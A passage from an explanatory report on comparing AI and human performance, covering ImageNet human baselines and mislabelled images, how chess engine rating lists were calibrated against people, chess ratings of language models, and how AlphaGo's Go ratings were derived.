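The new photographs in ImageNetV2 made an even larger difference. People's scores changed by less than a point, while the best model lost almost six points and fell behind every person tested. The new photographs weren't harder for these people, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop in the models' scores. A human baseline from the old photographs would still be about right on the new ones, unlike a model's score.

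Shankar and colleagues also report that their five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. By this measure, models had not yet overtaken people. But the people had practised more than in the earlier comparison, and both people and models had one guess instead of five, so we can't tell from the study how much each change contributed to the different result.

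There are two reasons to be cautious about the human scores. First, humans A, B and C had already reviewed the test photographs, though they did not look at them for six months before training. D and E had never seen the photographs, and both still beat the best model on the original set. Second, the five judged which answers were acceptable. They could not see their own answers while judging, and the researchers mixed in predictions from models, but the five were following a guide they had written themselves.

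### Model mistakes that reviewers overturned

By 2022 the remaining errors were few enough for people to check individually. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Google model, made on the photographs with multi-label annotations in *When does dough become a bagel?*. A panel of five looked at each photograph, discussed disagreements and sometimes searched for further evidence. In one case they confirmed that a plain yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background.

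The panel overturned 298 of the 676 apparent errors or found them unclear, usually because the prediction was right or the official label was faulty. That raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. Many of the overturned predictions had never been reviewed because no earlier model had made them. A fixed list of accepted labels therefore understates a new model's accuracy when the model makes correct predictions that nobody has reviewed.

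The panel judged about 40 percent of the 378 remaining mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues then rescored Human E, the best of the five people, with the updated labels. On the same 1,000 photographs, Human E scored 97.4 percent, ViT-3B 97.8 and a newer model called Greedy Soups 98.6. Both models beat the best person across all classes combined, which puts the crossing date under this rule between 2020 and 2022. Greedy Soups led on organisms, by 98.4 to 95.4 percent, but Human E was still ahead on objects, by 99.0 to 98.8.

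The human lead on objects is about one photograph out of roughly 590, so it is better called a tie. The models' lead on organisms is about 12 photographs out of 410. That result is less surprising, because the person had learned the breeds in a few months and the models had trained on enormous collections of labelled pictures.

The review could also have overstated the models' accuracy somewhat, because the panel looked only at photographs that a model had apparently got wrong. If a model's answer matched a wrong official label, the answer still counted as correct and nobody checked it.

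### How many official labels are wrong

ImageNet's organisers estimated that 99.7 percent of the labels were correct, based partly on the five errors they found in 1,500 test photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated all 50,000 validation photographs and found about 12 percent of the labels incorrect. The organisers had divided new photographs randomly between the validation and test sets, so the different procedures, rather than different photographs, can explain the fortyfold gap in error rates.

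ImageNet's labels began as search terms, and workers checked the resulting photographs against one class at a time. Someone who sees a single plausible label will often accept it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feather boa officially labelled "quill", which looks reasonable until one knows that "feather boa" is also on the list. The organisers also checked the finished labels one at a time, which can easily miss the same errors.

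Volkov's team had seven trained annotators work through groups of related classes. Before labelling anything, the annotators studied the pictures in each class and wrote down what distinguished it. They then drew a box around every prominent object and gave it all the labels that applied. They had label suggestions from models and could consult a website of expert-verified wildlife photographs. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same.

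The result, ReImageNet, has more than one label for 33.3 percent of the photographs. The 12 percent of incorrect labels consists of three groups:

- 5.5 percent of all photographs have a single valid label that differs from the official one.
- 2.8 percent have several valid labels, none of them official.
- 3.8 percent show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. The annotators also ignored objects that did not stand out, so an official label for something tiny could count as wrong. Some classes have no clear definition. "Tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers, so any definition makes some of its labels wrong.

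An earlier relabelling, ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), gives a similar figure to ReImageNet. Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from a set of models. Where the models and the official label did not all agree, five people judged each candidate. Among photographs with at least one valid label, the official label is wrong in 10.0 percent of cases according to ReaL and 8.6 percent according to ReImageNet. The share of wrong labels depends on how "wrong" is defined, but it is far more likely to be about 10 percent than 0.3 percent.

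### What wrong labels do to scores near the ceiling

If 12 percent of the official labels are wrong, a system that names a correct class for every photograph that has one can't have a top-1 accuracy much above 88 percent. Yet Vasudevan and colleagues list a model with 91.0 percent, so either the re-annotators rejected many correct labels or the best models have learned to reproduce wrong ones.

There is evidence that models do learn the labelling habits. Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so more than one label is valid. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a system choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30 percent of the time. The model Noisy Student matched it 71 percent of the time, which it could do because the training and test labels came from the same process.

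The figures for EVA-02, the most accurate model in Volkov and colleagues' comparison, allow a rough estimate of the effect. EVA-02 matches the official label on 91.3 percent of the 48,114 photographs with a valid class, or about 43,940. It gives a correct answer on at most 42,570 of the photographs whose official label is valid, so the other 1,370 or so matches must come from labels that the re-annotators rejected, a third of all the rejected labels in this group.

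Correcting the labels helps some models much more than others. EVA-02's accuracy rises by only 0.05 points, because it gains on some images but loses almost as much on those where its answer had matched the wrong label. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. The gap between the two models shrinks from 19 points to 14, even though neither model's answers change.

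Gains near the top of the old scale also correspond to smaller gains on the corrected ReaL labels. Among the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, an extra point of accuracy on the official labels was associated with an extra 0.86 points on ReaL for the weaker half and 0.51 for the stronger half. The official labels themselves score 90.02 percent on ReaL and Noisy Student scores 90.55, so by 2020 a model already matched the new labels slightly better than the old labels did.

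These problems affect the contest's top-5 curve less. The 2017 winner missed the official label on 2.25 percent of the test photographs. If 12 percent of those labels were wrong, its five guesses must still have included the official label for at least four-fifths of the mislabeled photographs. Wrong labels can't have produced the large fall in error since 2012, although they make the last percentage point or two of error hard to interpret.

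Scores also depend on which set of corrected labels is used. Greedy Soups and EVA-02 have similar accuracy on the official labels, but Greedy Soups gets 98.6 percent with the 2022 labels and EVA-02 gets 91.4 percent with ReImageNet. The 2022 reviewers started from existing labels and added correct predictions, whereas Volkov's team started from scratch. Human E's 97.4 percent should therefore be compared with scores on the 2022 labels. On a chart of ReImageNet scores, it would put people six points ahead of EVA-02, and nobody could tell how much of that lead came from the difference in labels.

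## Chess ratings: separate pools of humans and machines

The chess curve on charts of AI progress shows the rating of the best program rising from 1985 to 2023 and ending more than 700 points above the highest human rating on record. Almost all of the curve is based on games between programs. The ratings were last corrected against human results in 2000, so since 2012 the curve has compared programs only with other programs. Programs are much stronger than people under any plausible correction, but the size of their lead and the date they overtook people both depend on how the human and program rating pools are joined.

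### The Swedish list

From 1984 onwards the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), a group of hobbyists, played chess programs against each other and published their ratings. Each entry on its list is one version of a program on one type of computer. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports ratings based on 162,991 games among 435 entries.

The games are slow, with two hours per side for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that. Sandin and Haworth (2020) give a rating of 3,558 for Stockfish 11, the leader in July 2020. It had scored 76 percent in 330 games against opponents averaging 3,354, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 points under the Elo formula. The 95 percent interval for its rating runs from 3,516 to 3,606. This interval accounts for chance in those games, but not for an error in the level of the whole list, which would shift every program's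 rating by the same amount.

Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the top rating on the SSDF list for each year from 1985 to 2023. The compilers read the values through 2019 off a Chess.com video because they had no other format. The chart also has lines for human players, but its notes explain only where the programs' ratings come from. SSDF tested programs that its members could run at home, so the data leave out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

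### How SSDF matched its list to human ratings

Games between programs determine only the differences between the programs' ratings. SSDF also wanted its ratings to resemble human ratings, so it set their general level using tournament games between computers and Swedish players. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists the changes SSDF made.

| Year | Points taken off every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, followed by another 23 |
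| 1986 | 17–22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The cuts of the 1980s add up to about 180 points. All seven adjustments lowered the ratings. Random errors would have needed corrections in both directions, so something was probably inflating the ratings, although some of the early cuts may have corrected the same mistake in stages.

*Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprints a statement by SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explaining why SSDF cut its ratings in 2000. The level of the list had stayed the same since the summer of 1991 and depended on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. SSDF had not managed to arrange more such games. It had since become clear that the best programs on the latest hardware did worse against people than the list implied. Karlsson did not know why, but he suggested that people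 may have learned to play against computers, that Swedish ratings may have differed from international ones, or that games among computers may have spread the ratings out.

SSDF therefore compared its list with recent tournament games between computers and people, which Chris Carson had compiled, and concluded that the list was about 100 points too high. Sonas, a chess statistician, says that this calculation used about 100 games. The human players' average rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, was below 2400, and only two of the events included really strong players. The correction was based mainly on results against players about 400 points weaker than the world champion.

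*More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data* (Koroljow, 2000) analyzed 168 games from the same compilation, in which programs had scored 64.3 percent. A single program rated 2542 would have achieved that result. The 95 percent interval was 2504 to 2579, so the rating was uncertain by nearly 40 points in either direction, even with more games than SSDF used.

SSDF made no further correction after 2000. It kept the list continuous by playing new programs and computers against older ones, so a program's place on the human scale in 2023 depends on a long chain of games going back to the results of the late 1990s. Any error in converting results between programs into human rating points could accumulate along the chain.

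New games against people, even a match of 100, would now be a poor check on the list. Magnus Carlsen holds the record for the highest human rating, 2,882. By the Elo formula, a player of that strength would expect to score about 2 points in 100 games against a program rated 3,558, or about 3.5 points if the program's true rating on the human scale were 100 lower. Chance could easily hide a difference of 1.5 points over that many games.

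### A match in 1997 and a rating in 2006

The date when chess programs overtook the best humans varies within a ten-year period, depending on the method. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts it in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the SSDF list, above the highest human rating until then, Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Most people would say 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes that match and an earlier one. *Humans Are No Match For Computers In Chess World* (Lyman, 2008) treats a 2006 match as decisive.

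| Date | Machine's result | Human opponent or rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Deep Blue wins a game at tournament pace but loses the match 2–4 | Kasparov |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue wins a match 3.5–2.5 | Kasparov, rated 2820 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 reaches 2,902 on the SSDF list | Kasparov's record of 2,851 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz wins a match 4–2 | World champion Vladimir Kramnik |

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 512 special chess chips and examined roughly 200 million positions per second, about twice as many as the year before. IBM had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on its chess knowledge. The team had prepared in secret, so Kasparov knew very little about the new version. IBM was Kasparov's opponent, sponsored the match and paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat don't question the officials' integrity and point out that Kasparov had not objected to the same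 arrangement in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. In the second game Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. In the sixth game he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and lost in 19 moves.

Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, called Deep Blue's win over Kasparov a milestone but didn't think it showed that Deep Blue was better than the best human players. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and missed his chances. Deep Blue had also shown only that it could compete with one grandmaster, and another, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given it more trouble.

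Six games were too few to show reliably whether Kasparov or the machine was stronger. If the two had been equally strong and each game had a 50 percent chance of ending in a draw, the machine would still have won the match about 39 percent of the time. A machine rated 100 points below Kasparov would have won about one such match in ten. A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but the true difference could have been a hundred points or more in either direction.

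A rating estimates how a player would do on average against many opponents, so it needs many games, whereas a match result covers one occasion and its conditions. Deep Blue never played enough games to get a rating, and IBM dismantled it after the match. At the time, the top programs on the SSDF list were still more than 200 points behind Kasparov. According to *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003), the first rating above 2600 came around 1999. The match and the list give different dates partly because they cover different machines.

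Games from the following years suggest that programs had drawn level with the best players but not passed them. Sonas found that the last seven events in which a computer faced people rated 2700 or higher had all ended in a tie. In *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* (2003), Sonas calculated from 742 games against people over 15 years that the performance of leading computers had risen by about 30 points a year. But in the most recent years, computers had improved only against people rated below 2550.

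Sonas thought the deadlock might last another ten years. Three years later, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in another short match. Under the same assumptions as before, an equally strong program would win by at least 4–2 about 19 percent of the time. Still, the match and the rating list both indicate 2006, so that date is better supported than it would be by either alone.

The date when a program's rating first passed the human record depends on the level at which SSDF set its list. Rybka 1.2 passed Kasparov's record by 51 points in 2006, about half of the 100 points that SSDF cut from its ratings in 2000. The top program passed 2800 in July 2003. Without the cut, its rating would have been above 2900, and the crossing date would have been no later than 2003. With another 100-point cut, Rybka 1.2 would not have passed the record in 2006.

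### Hardware, software and playing conditions

A new top rating on the SSDF list can come from a better program, a faster computer or both. In 2003, Sonas estimated that new hardware had been adding about 40 points a year and new software about 30. Ratings on the list had thus been rising by about 70 points a year, more than twice as fast as the computers' results against people had been improving.

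The most recent lists allow a more direct comparison, because SSDF tested the program Arasan 23.4 on two computers. It scored 3,524 points on an eight-core machine and 3,439 on an older one with a Q6600 processor, so hardware made a difference of 85 points. That figure is rough, because the rating on the newer machine is based on only 160 games. On the older computer, version 23.4 was 202 points ahead of version 21.2, a gain that must come from software.

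Hardware and software gains can be hard to separate when they coincide. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds steady progress on the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal improvement. SSDF had just introduced the Q6600 processor to its testing, and a much stronger version of Rybka had appeared at about the same time. In a 2013 analysis that AI Impacts quotes, Katja Grace compared the list with two others that had not changed their hardware. Those lists also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less, and 120 points was also the average gain of all programs on the SSDF list. About 120 points of the jump therefore seem to come from hardware and the rest from software.

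Lc0, a neural-network program that SSDF ran with a graphics card, led from 2022, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022). It was 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13, a lead so small that it depends on which graphics card the testers own. This matters little for judging how well machines play, but it means the curve can't be used to measure the progress of chess programming alone.

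Time limits also affect ratings. Engines make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the differences between them shrink. CCRL, another group of engine testers, keeps separate lists for slower games and for blitz games with two minutes per side plus a second per move (Banks, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)*). Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3,800 points in blitz and 3,600 in the slower games, according to the opening post of De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026). De Billoëz concluded that one of the numbers must be wrong, but John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that both could be right because the lists are unconnected pools.

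SSDF's ratings also reflect each program's opening book, the stored moves it plays at the start of a game. Rebel 16.2 used a book by a specialist, Jeroen Noomen, while Lc0 used a free one. Sonas points out that developers can play thousands of games against older commercial programs to find weaknesses in their books. Exploiting these weaknesses raises a program's rating on the list but helps less against people.

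To measure how much the starting position matters, Kominek had ten top engines play twelve weaker ones from 324 starting arrangements of the pieces. The two groups were about 160 points apart overall, but the gap ranged from about 80 to 240 points depending on the arrangement. The normal starting position gave the third-smallest gap. A tester can therefore make the same engines look close or far apart in strength by choosing the starting position.

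### Do games among programs exaggerate the differences?

The repeated cuts to the SSDF list made some people suspect that the spread of its ratings was wrong as well as their overall level. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. Programs of the time all played in much the same way, with the same strengths in short-range tactics and weaknesses in strategy. A program that calculated slightly further than another covered everything its opponent did and more, so it won consistently. People differ from each other and from programs in more ways, so a small advantage in one of them counts for less.

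As a remedy, Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between programs, and using results against people to find the right value. A score of 0.76 would then mean a lead of 100 to 150 points instead of 200.

Some evidence from games against humans fits this argument. Sonas reports that the top programs of 2003 were about 200 points above those of 2000 on the SSDF list. But computers' performance against people rose by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. The periods don't match exactly, and the opponents changed, so the ratio of about three to one is only a rough guide to how much the SSDF list stretches rating differences.

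Sonas's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) describes a related pattern, in which computers did worse than the formula predicted when they were more than 100 points stronger than their human opponents, and better than predicted against people rated above 2600. The program Shredder, for example, scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, although the average opponent was 120 points weaker in one of them. That score corresponds to a rating of about 2740 against the stronger field and 2620 against the weaker one. Ten games are too few to prove much, but Sonas found the same tendency in a larger set of games.

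ChessBase's *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* gives another possible explanation for this pattern besides similarity between programs. It attributes the pattern to draws. A player needs a considerable advantage to win a chess game, especially against a grandmaster, and the Elo model does not account for this. If draws are the cause, the formula would also overestimate a strong human player's expected score against a much weaker one, and the human ratings would be partly at fault.

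Sources disagree about how much, if at all, engine rating lists now stretch differences in strength compared with the human scale. Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, estimated that differences between engines rated 2600 to 3500 should be divided by about 1.5 to fit the human scale. At lower levels the error seemed to go the other way. Laskos usually beat a very small program rated 1900 on the CCRL list and thought its human rating should be no more than 1500, mostly because people could exploit its faults.

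Larry Kaufman, co-author of the program Komodo, replied that the old evidence for a stretch might be out of date. FIDE used to rate nobody below 2200, which squeezed human ratings together, but it had since lowered the limit to 1000. Kaufman also doubted that anyone could test the claim at the highest ratings, since no one is rated above 2900 and he knew of no recorded games between engines and people rated much above 2800.

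Kaufman is right that the factor of 1.5 is mostly guesswork at these levels, but we can still use it to check how much the results depend on it. The next table applies the factor to the SSDF list, assuming the list was accurate at 2600, and compares its effect with that of 100-point errors in the list's level.

| Version of the list | Rybka 1.2 in 2006 | Lc0 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,902 | 3,610 |
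| Without the cut of 2000 | 3,002 | 3,710 |
| With another cut of 100 points | 2,802 | 3,510 |
| Differences above 2600 divided by 1.5 | 2,801 | 3,273 |
| Highest human rating up to then | 2,851 | 2,882 |

Whether a program had passed the best human rating in 2006 depends on the row. By 2023 the program is far ahead in every row, but its lead ranges from about 390 to about 830 points. A reader can safely conclude from the curve that the best programs are now stronger than any person, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

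### Draws at the top

Near the top of the list, draws instead compress the rating differences. Suppose a program can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. Even if it loses the rest, its rating can fall only a limited distance below a stronger program's.

| Share of games drawn | Stronger program's score if it wins the rest | Largest possible rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 382 |
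| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |

Kominek found signs of this in Stockfish from version 12 onwards, which always secured draws from some starting positions. Another participant in De Billoëz's thread, Peter Berger, reported that the much older program Crafty always managed at least one draw in about ten slow games against the latest engines. One draw in ten would limit the rating gap between Crafty and those engines to about 510 points. To distinguish engines by strength, some testers now start games from positions in which one side has an advantage, as in Stefan Pohl Computer Chess' *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (2026).

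Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that ratings must have a ceiling. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then a perfect player can't beat another one. The reasoning is sound, but Friedel gives no calculation for his estimate of around 4000. The ceiling would also differ between rating lists. On the CCRL lists, Stockfish is rated 200 points higher in blitz than in slower games, and a tester who chose less drawish openings would get larger rating gaps.

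Stretching and compression can both be real, since stretching concerns the years when programs regularly beat each other and compression concerns engines that seldom lose. Together they make the slope of the chess curve hard to interpret. SSDF's top rating rose by 52 points between July 2020 and May 2023, or about 18 a year, compared with the 70 a year that Sonas found around 2003. Progress may have slowed, but draws alone could produce much of the flattening. Adding a human line to the chart does not help decide between these explanations, because no human results entered the ratings in either period.

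### Chess played by language models

Since 2025, charts and news reports have also given chess ratings for general language models, which produce moves as text and were not built to play chess. In August 2025 the contest platform Kaggle, together with Google DeepMind, held an exhibition tournament between eight of them, which OpenAI's o3 won. Kaggle also produced a ranking it called "Elo-like" from more games. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, xAI's Grok. An engine needs an estimated 3,000 points to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading computer chess event.

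The exhibition was a knockout, so a single bad match could eliminate a model. For the ranking, every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred games for each pair, but the organisers later gave the number as 40 or more. Either number is enough to separate o3 from Grok if their 291-point gap is about right, because o3 would then score 84 percent against Grok. Like games among engines, games among language models determine only the differences between their ratings. The models' "human ratings" are estimates because no humans played in the ranking games.

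Illegal moves are a further difficulty that doesn't arise with engines. Kaggle's models had only text, with no chess tools or software to check a move before they played it. Other tests let a model try once more after an illegal move, or ask for a list of legal moves. These choices can change a rating a lot. Suppose a model picks a legal move 99 percent of the time and has to make 40 moves in a game. It will get through only 67 percent of its games without an illegal move. If it forfeits the others and is otherwise as good as its opponent, it will score an average of 0.33 per game and appear about 120 rating points weaker. With one retry per move, and the same chance of success on the second attempt, almost all of that difference disappears.

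*ChessBench* (2026) reports that giving Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, a list of legal moves raised its share of legal answers from 8 to 73 percent. The paper names Claude.ai as its author, so these figures need independent confirmation. When the leaderboard *LLM Chess* began in 2024, its opponent picked legal moves at random, and most models could barely compete with it. Many lost because they broke the rules or failed to follow the instructions, and others reached the 200-move limit. A low rating on such a test can therefore mean that a model plays badly, loses track of the board, or can't follow the required format.

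Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard and did much better than the Gemini 2.5 generation. This is good evidence that language models have improved at chess under Kaggle's rules, but it doesn't directly compare them with people or Stockfish.

To place a language model on the human or engine scale, testers need it to play opponents already rated on that scale. Some use a chess engine set to different strengths, which gives a usable estimate if those settings match human ratings and the report states what happens after an illegal move. Without such games, adding o3's 1,686 points to the end of the SSDF curve would show computer chess falling by more than 1,900 points in two years, when only the kind of program and its rating pool had changed.

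## Go: handicap stones, matches and self-play ratings

Go programs overtook the best human players between March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and May 2017, when a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. These matches were 14 months apart, compared with about ten years for chess. The size of the programs' lead is much less certain. The best-known ratings put AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, about 1,500 points above the best human, but they are based on at most 15 games against people, none of them played by AlphaGo Zero. Since 2022, people have also learned to beat programs that are far stronger than any professional in ordinary games.

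### Handicap stones and server ranks before 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Black moves first, so White usually receives extra points, called komi. A weaker player can take Black and start with several stones already on the board. The number of these handicap stones needed to make a game even is the traditional measure of the gap in strength between two players, and one stone corresponds to about one amateur rank.

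Handicap games let people compare programs with human players long before any program could beat a professional on equal terms. Early programs lost even with ten or more extra stones. Zen, a Japanese commercial program, beat the professional Takemiya Masaki twice in 2012, first with five stones and then with four. On 23 March 2016 it beat another professional, Kobayashi Koichi, with three stones. Eight days earlier, AlphaGo had finished its match against Lee Sedol, which it won without a handicap.

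Programs also earned ranks on KGS, an internet server where they played against people. Zen reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, in 2011. Crazy Stone, another leading program, had reached 6 dan by March 2014.

Handicap results and server ranks are both hard to put on the same scale as later ratings. A win with three stones doesn't show whether two would have been enough, and a few games are too few to show how often the program would win again. A server rank applies only to one version of a program, on one computer, at one speed of play. Zen, for example, earned its 5 dan rank on 26 processor cores at 15 seconds a move.

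Converting ranks into rating points adds a further error. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates one amateur rank on KGS with roughly 230 points. By that rule, Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, should be 920 points above Pachi, an open-source program at 2 dan, but the gap in the paper's own tournament was 631 points.

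### AlphaGo's matches against professionals

AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines them with a search through possible continuations. It played three well-known matches, all without handicap stones.

| Opponent and date | AlphaGo's result | AlphaGo's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion, October 2015 | 5–0 in formal games, 3–2 in informal games | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs |
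| Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 4–1 | 48 TPUs across many machines |
| Ke Jie, ranked first in the world, May 2017 | 3–0 | One machine |

Okun reported from the Ke Jie match that AlphaGo used one TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks. DeepMind's later tests of AlphaGo Master, the version that played Ke Jie, used four.

Fan Hui chose the time limits for his match. In the formal games, each side had an hour plus three 30-second periods. Both of his wins came in the informal games, which had only the 30-second periods. In Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo, each side had two hours plus three 60-second periods.

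A program only as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win over him was by itself limited evidence that it was stronger. A program equal to Ke Jie would win 3–0 one time in eight. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins against top professionals in January 2017 were much better evidence. A program that wins 95 percent of its games would win 60 in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so Master was very probably at least 500 rating points stronger than its average opponent.

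Winning margins are a weaker measure of strength. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by only half a point in their first game, but professionals at the event thought it played slackly once it was ahead.

### How DeepMind calculated the 2016 ratings

The ratings in the 2016 paper come from a tournament that DeepMind ran itself. The calculation had four steps:

1. Versions of AlphaGo played Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and two other programs, with about five seconds a move.
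2. The team added the ten games against Fan Hui, ignoring the longer time limits.
3. A standard rating program, BayesElo, estimated the ratings that best fitted all the results.
4. The team set the level of the scale so that Fan Hui had 2,908 points, his rating on a public list of professionals.

The version that played Fan Hui was rated 3,140, or 232 points above him. The ten games alone imply nearly the same lead, 241 points, because it won eight of them. The informal games alone would imply a lead of 70 points, while the 5–0 score in the formal games sets no upper limit on the lead. Allowing for chance, an 8–2 score is consistent with anything from equal strength to a lead of nearly 500 points.

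AlphaGo's rating relative to Fan Hui's also depended on its hardware. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo was rated 18 points below him, at 2,890. A chart of single-machine ratings would have placed it just below the European champion in 2015.

The estimated rating gap between AlphaGo and older programs has a different weakness. AlphaGo won almost every game, so a single result can shift the estimate by more than 100 points. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against these programs. If all its opponents had been equally strong, that score would correspond to a lead of about 1,080 points, and a second loss would have reduced the lead to about 960.

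Silver and colleagues therefore also gave AlphaGo's opponents four handicap stones. White kept the usual komi, so the four stones were worth only three free moves. AlphaGo won 77 percent of these games against Crazy Stone, a lead of about 210 rating points. Its lead without the handicap was 961, so each free move was worth about 250 points. That is close to the paper's 230 points for one amateur rank, but it isn't an independent check, because the same tournament produced both ratings.

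### From 3,144 to 5,185 points

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) extended the scale to AlphaGo Zero, a new program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. The team ran another tournament at five seconds a move, kept the older programs' ratings at their 2016 values, and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

| Version | Rating | Points above the version before | Human opponent in the rating data |
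|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 327 | None |

According to the paper, the human matches were necessary because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But only the two oldest versions played in those matches. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes entirely from games among programs.

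DeepMind (2017) published the ratings as a bar chart running from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero, and others soon used the chart to judge the gap between AlphaGo Zero and human players. An article published by the World Economic Forum in 2017 compared AlphaGo Zero's rating of almost 5,200 with Ke Jie's of about 3,700 and called the difference "astonishingly large". The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) gave the gap between the machine and the best human players as one measure of how great the achievement was.

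Taken literally, a lead of 1,485 points means Ke Jie would win about one game in 5,200 against AlphaGo Zero. Nobody has tested this, and a human couldn't play enough games to do so. Master's 60 straight wins fit its published lead of about 1,160 points over Ke Jie, but they would fit a lead of 600 points nearly as well.

The World Economic Forum article also noted that the gap in Go was far bigger than the 600 points between the best chess program and Magnus Carlsen. Draws hold down rating gaps in chess, but the half point in the 7.5-point komi made them impossible in AlphaGo's games, so the bigger gap doesn't show that Go programs are further ahead of people.

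The ratings predict results between versions of AlphaGo well. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a match with two hours per side, which corresponds to a lead of 363 rating points. Its lead in the earlier tournament, played at five seconds per move, was 327 points.

### Adding up wins between versions

An Elo rating represents strength as a single number, so leads add up. If A is 400 points ahead of B, and B is 400 ahead of C, then A is 800 ahead of C. Results between real players may not fit this pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

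Self-play can make the sums too large even without such a cycle. Suppose each new version of a program wins 90 percent of its games against the version before. Each step adds 382 points to its rating, so three steps add 1,145. If part of each gain came from exploiting weaknesses that only the previous version had, the program might gain only 300 points against people over the same three steps, and both figures could be right because they were measured against different opponents.

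AlphaGo trains by self-play, so it is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, according to a reply quoted in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released*, apparently from one of AlphaGo's developers. The reply gives this as a reason for caution about tests in which newer versions gave older ones handicap stones. Okun also describes these tests, and the table compares the handicaps with the published ratings.

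| Stronger program | Weaker program | Handicap stones | Rating gap | Points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1,215 | 304 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 595 | 198 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 | 1,119 | 373 |

The step from Lee to Master was the same size as the step from Fan to Lee in handicap stones, but almost twice as large in rating points. Stronger players may waste less of a head start, which would make each stone worth more points at higher levels, but that wouldn't explain why the middle row has the lowest value.

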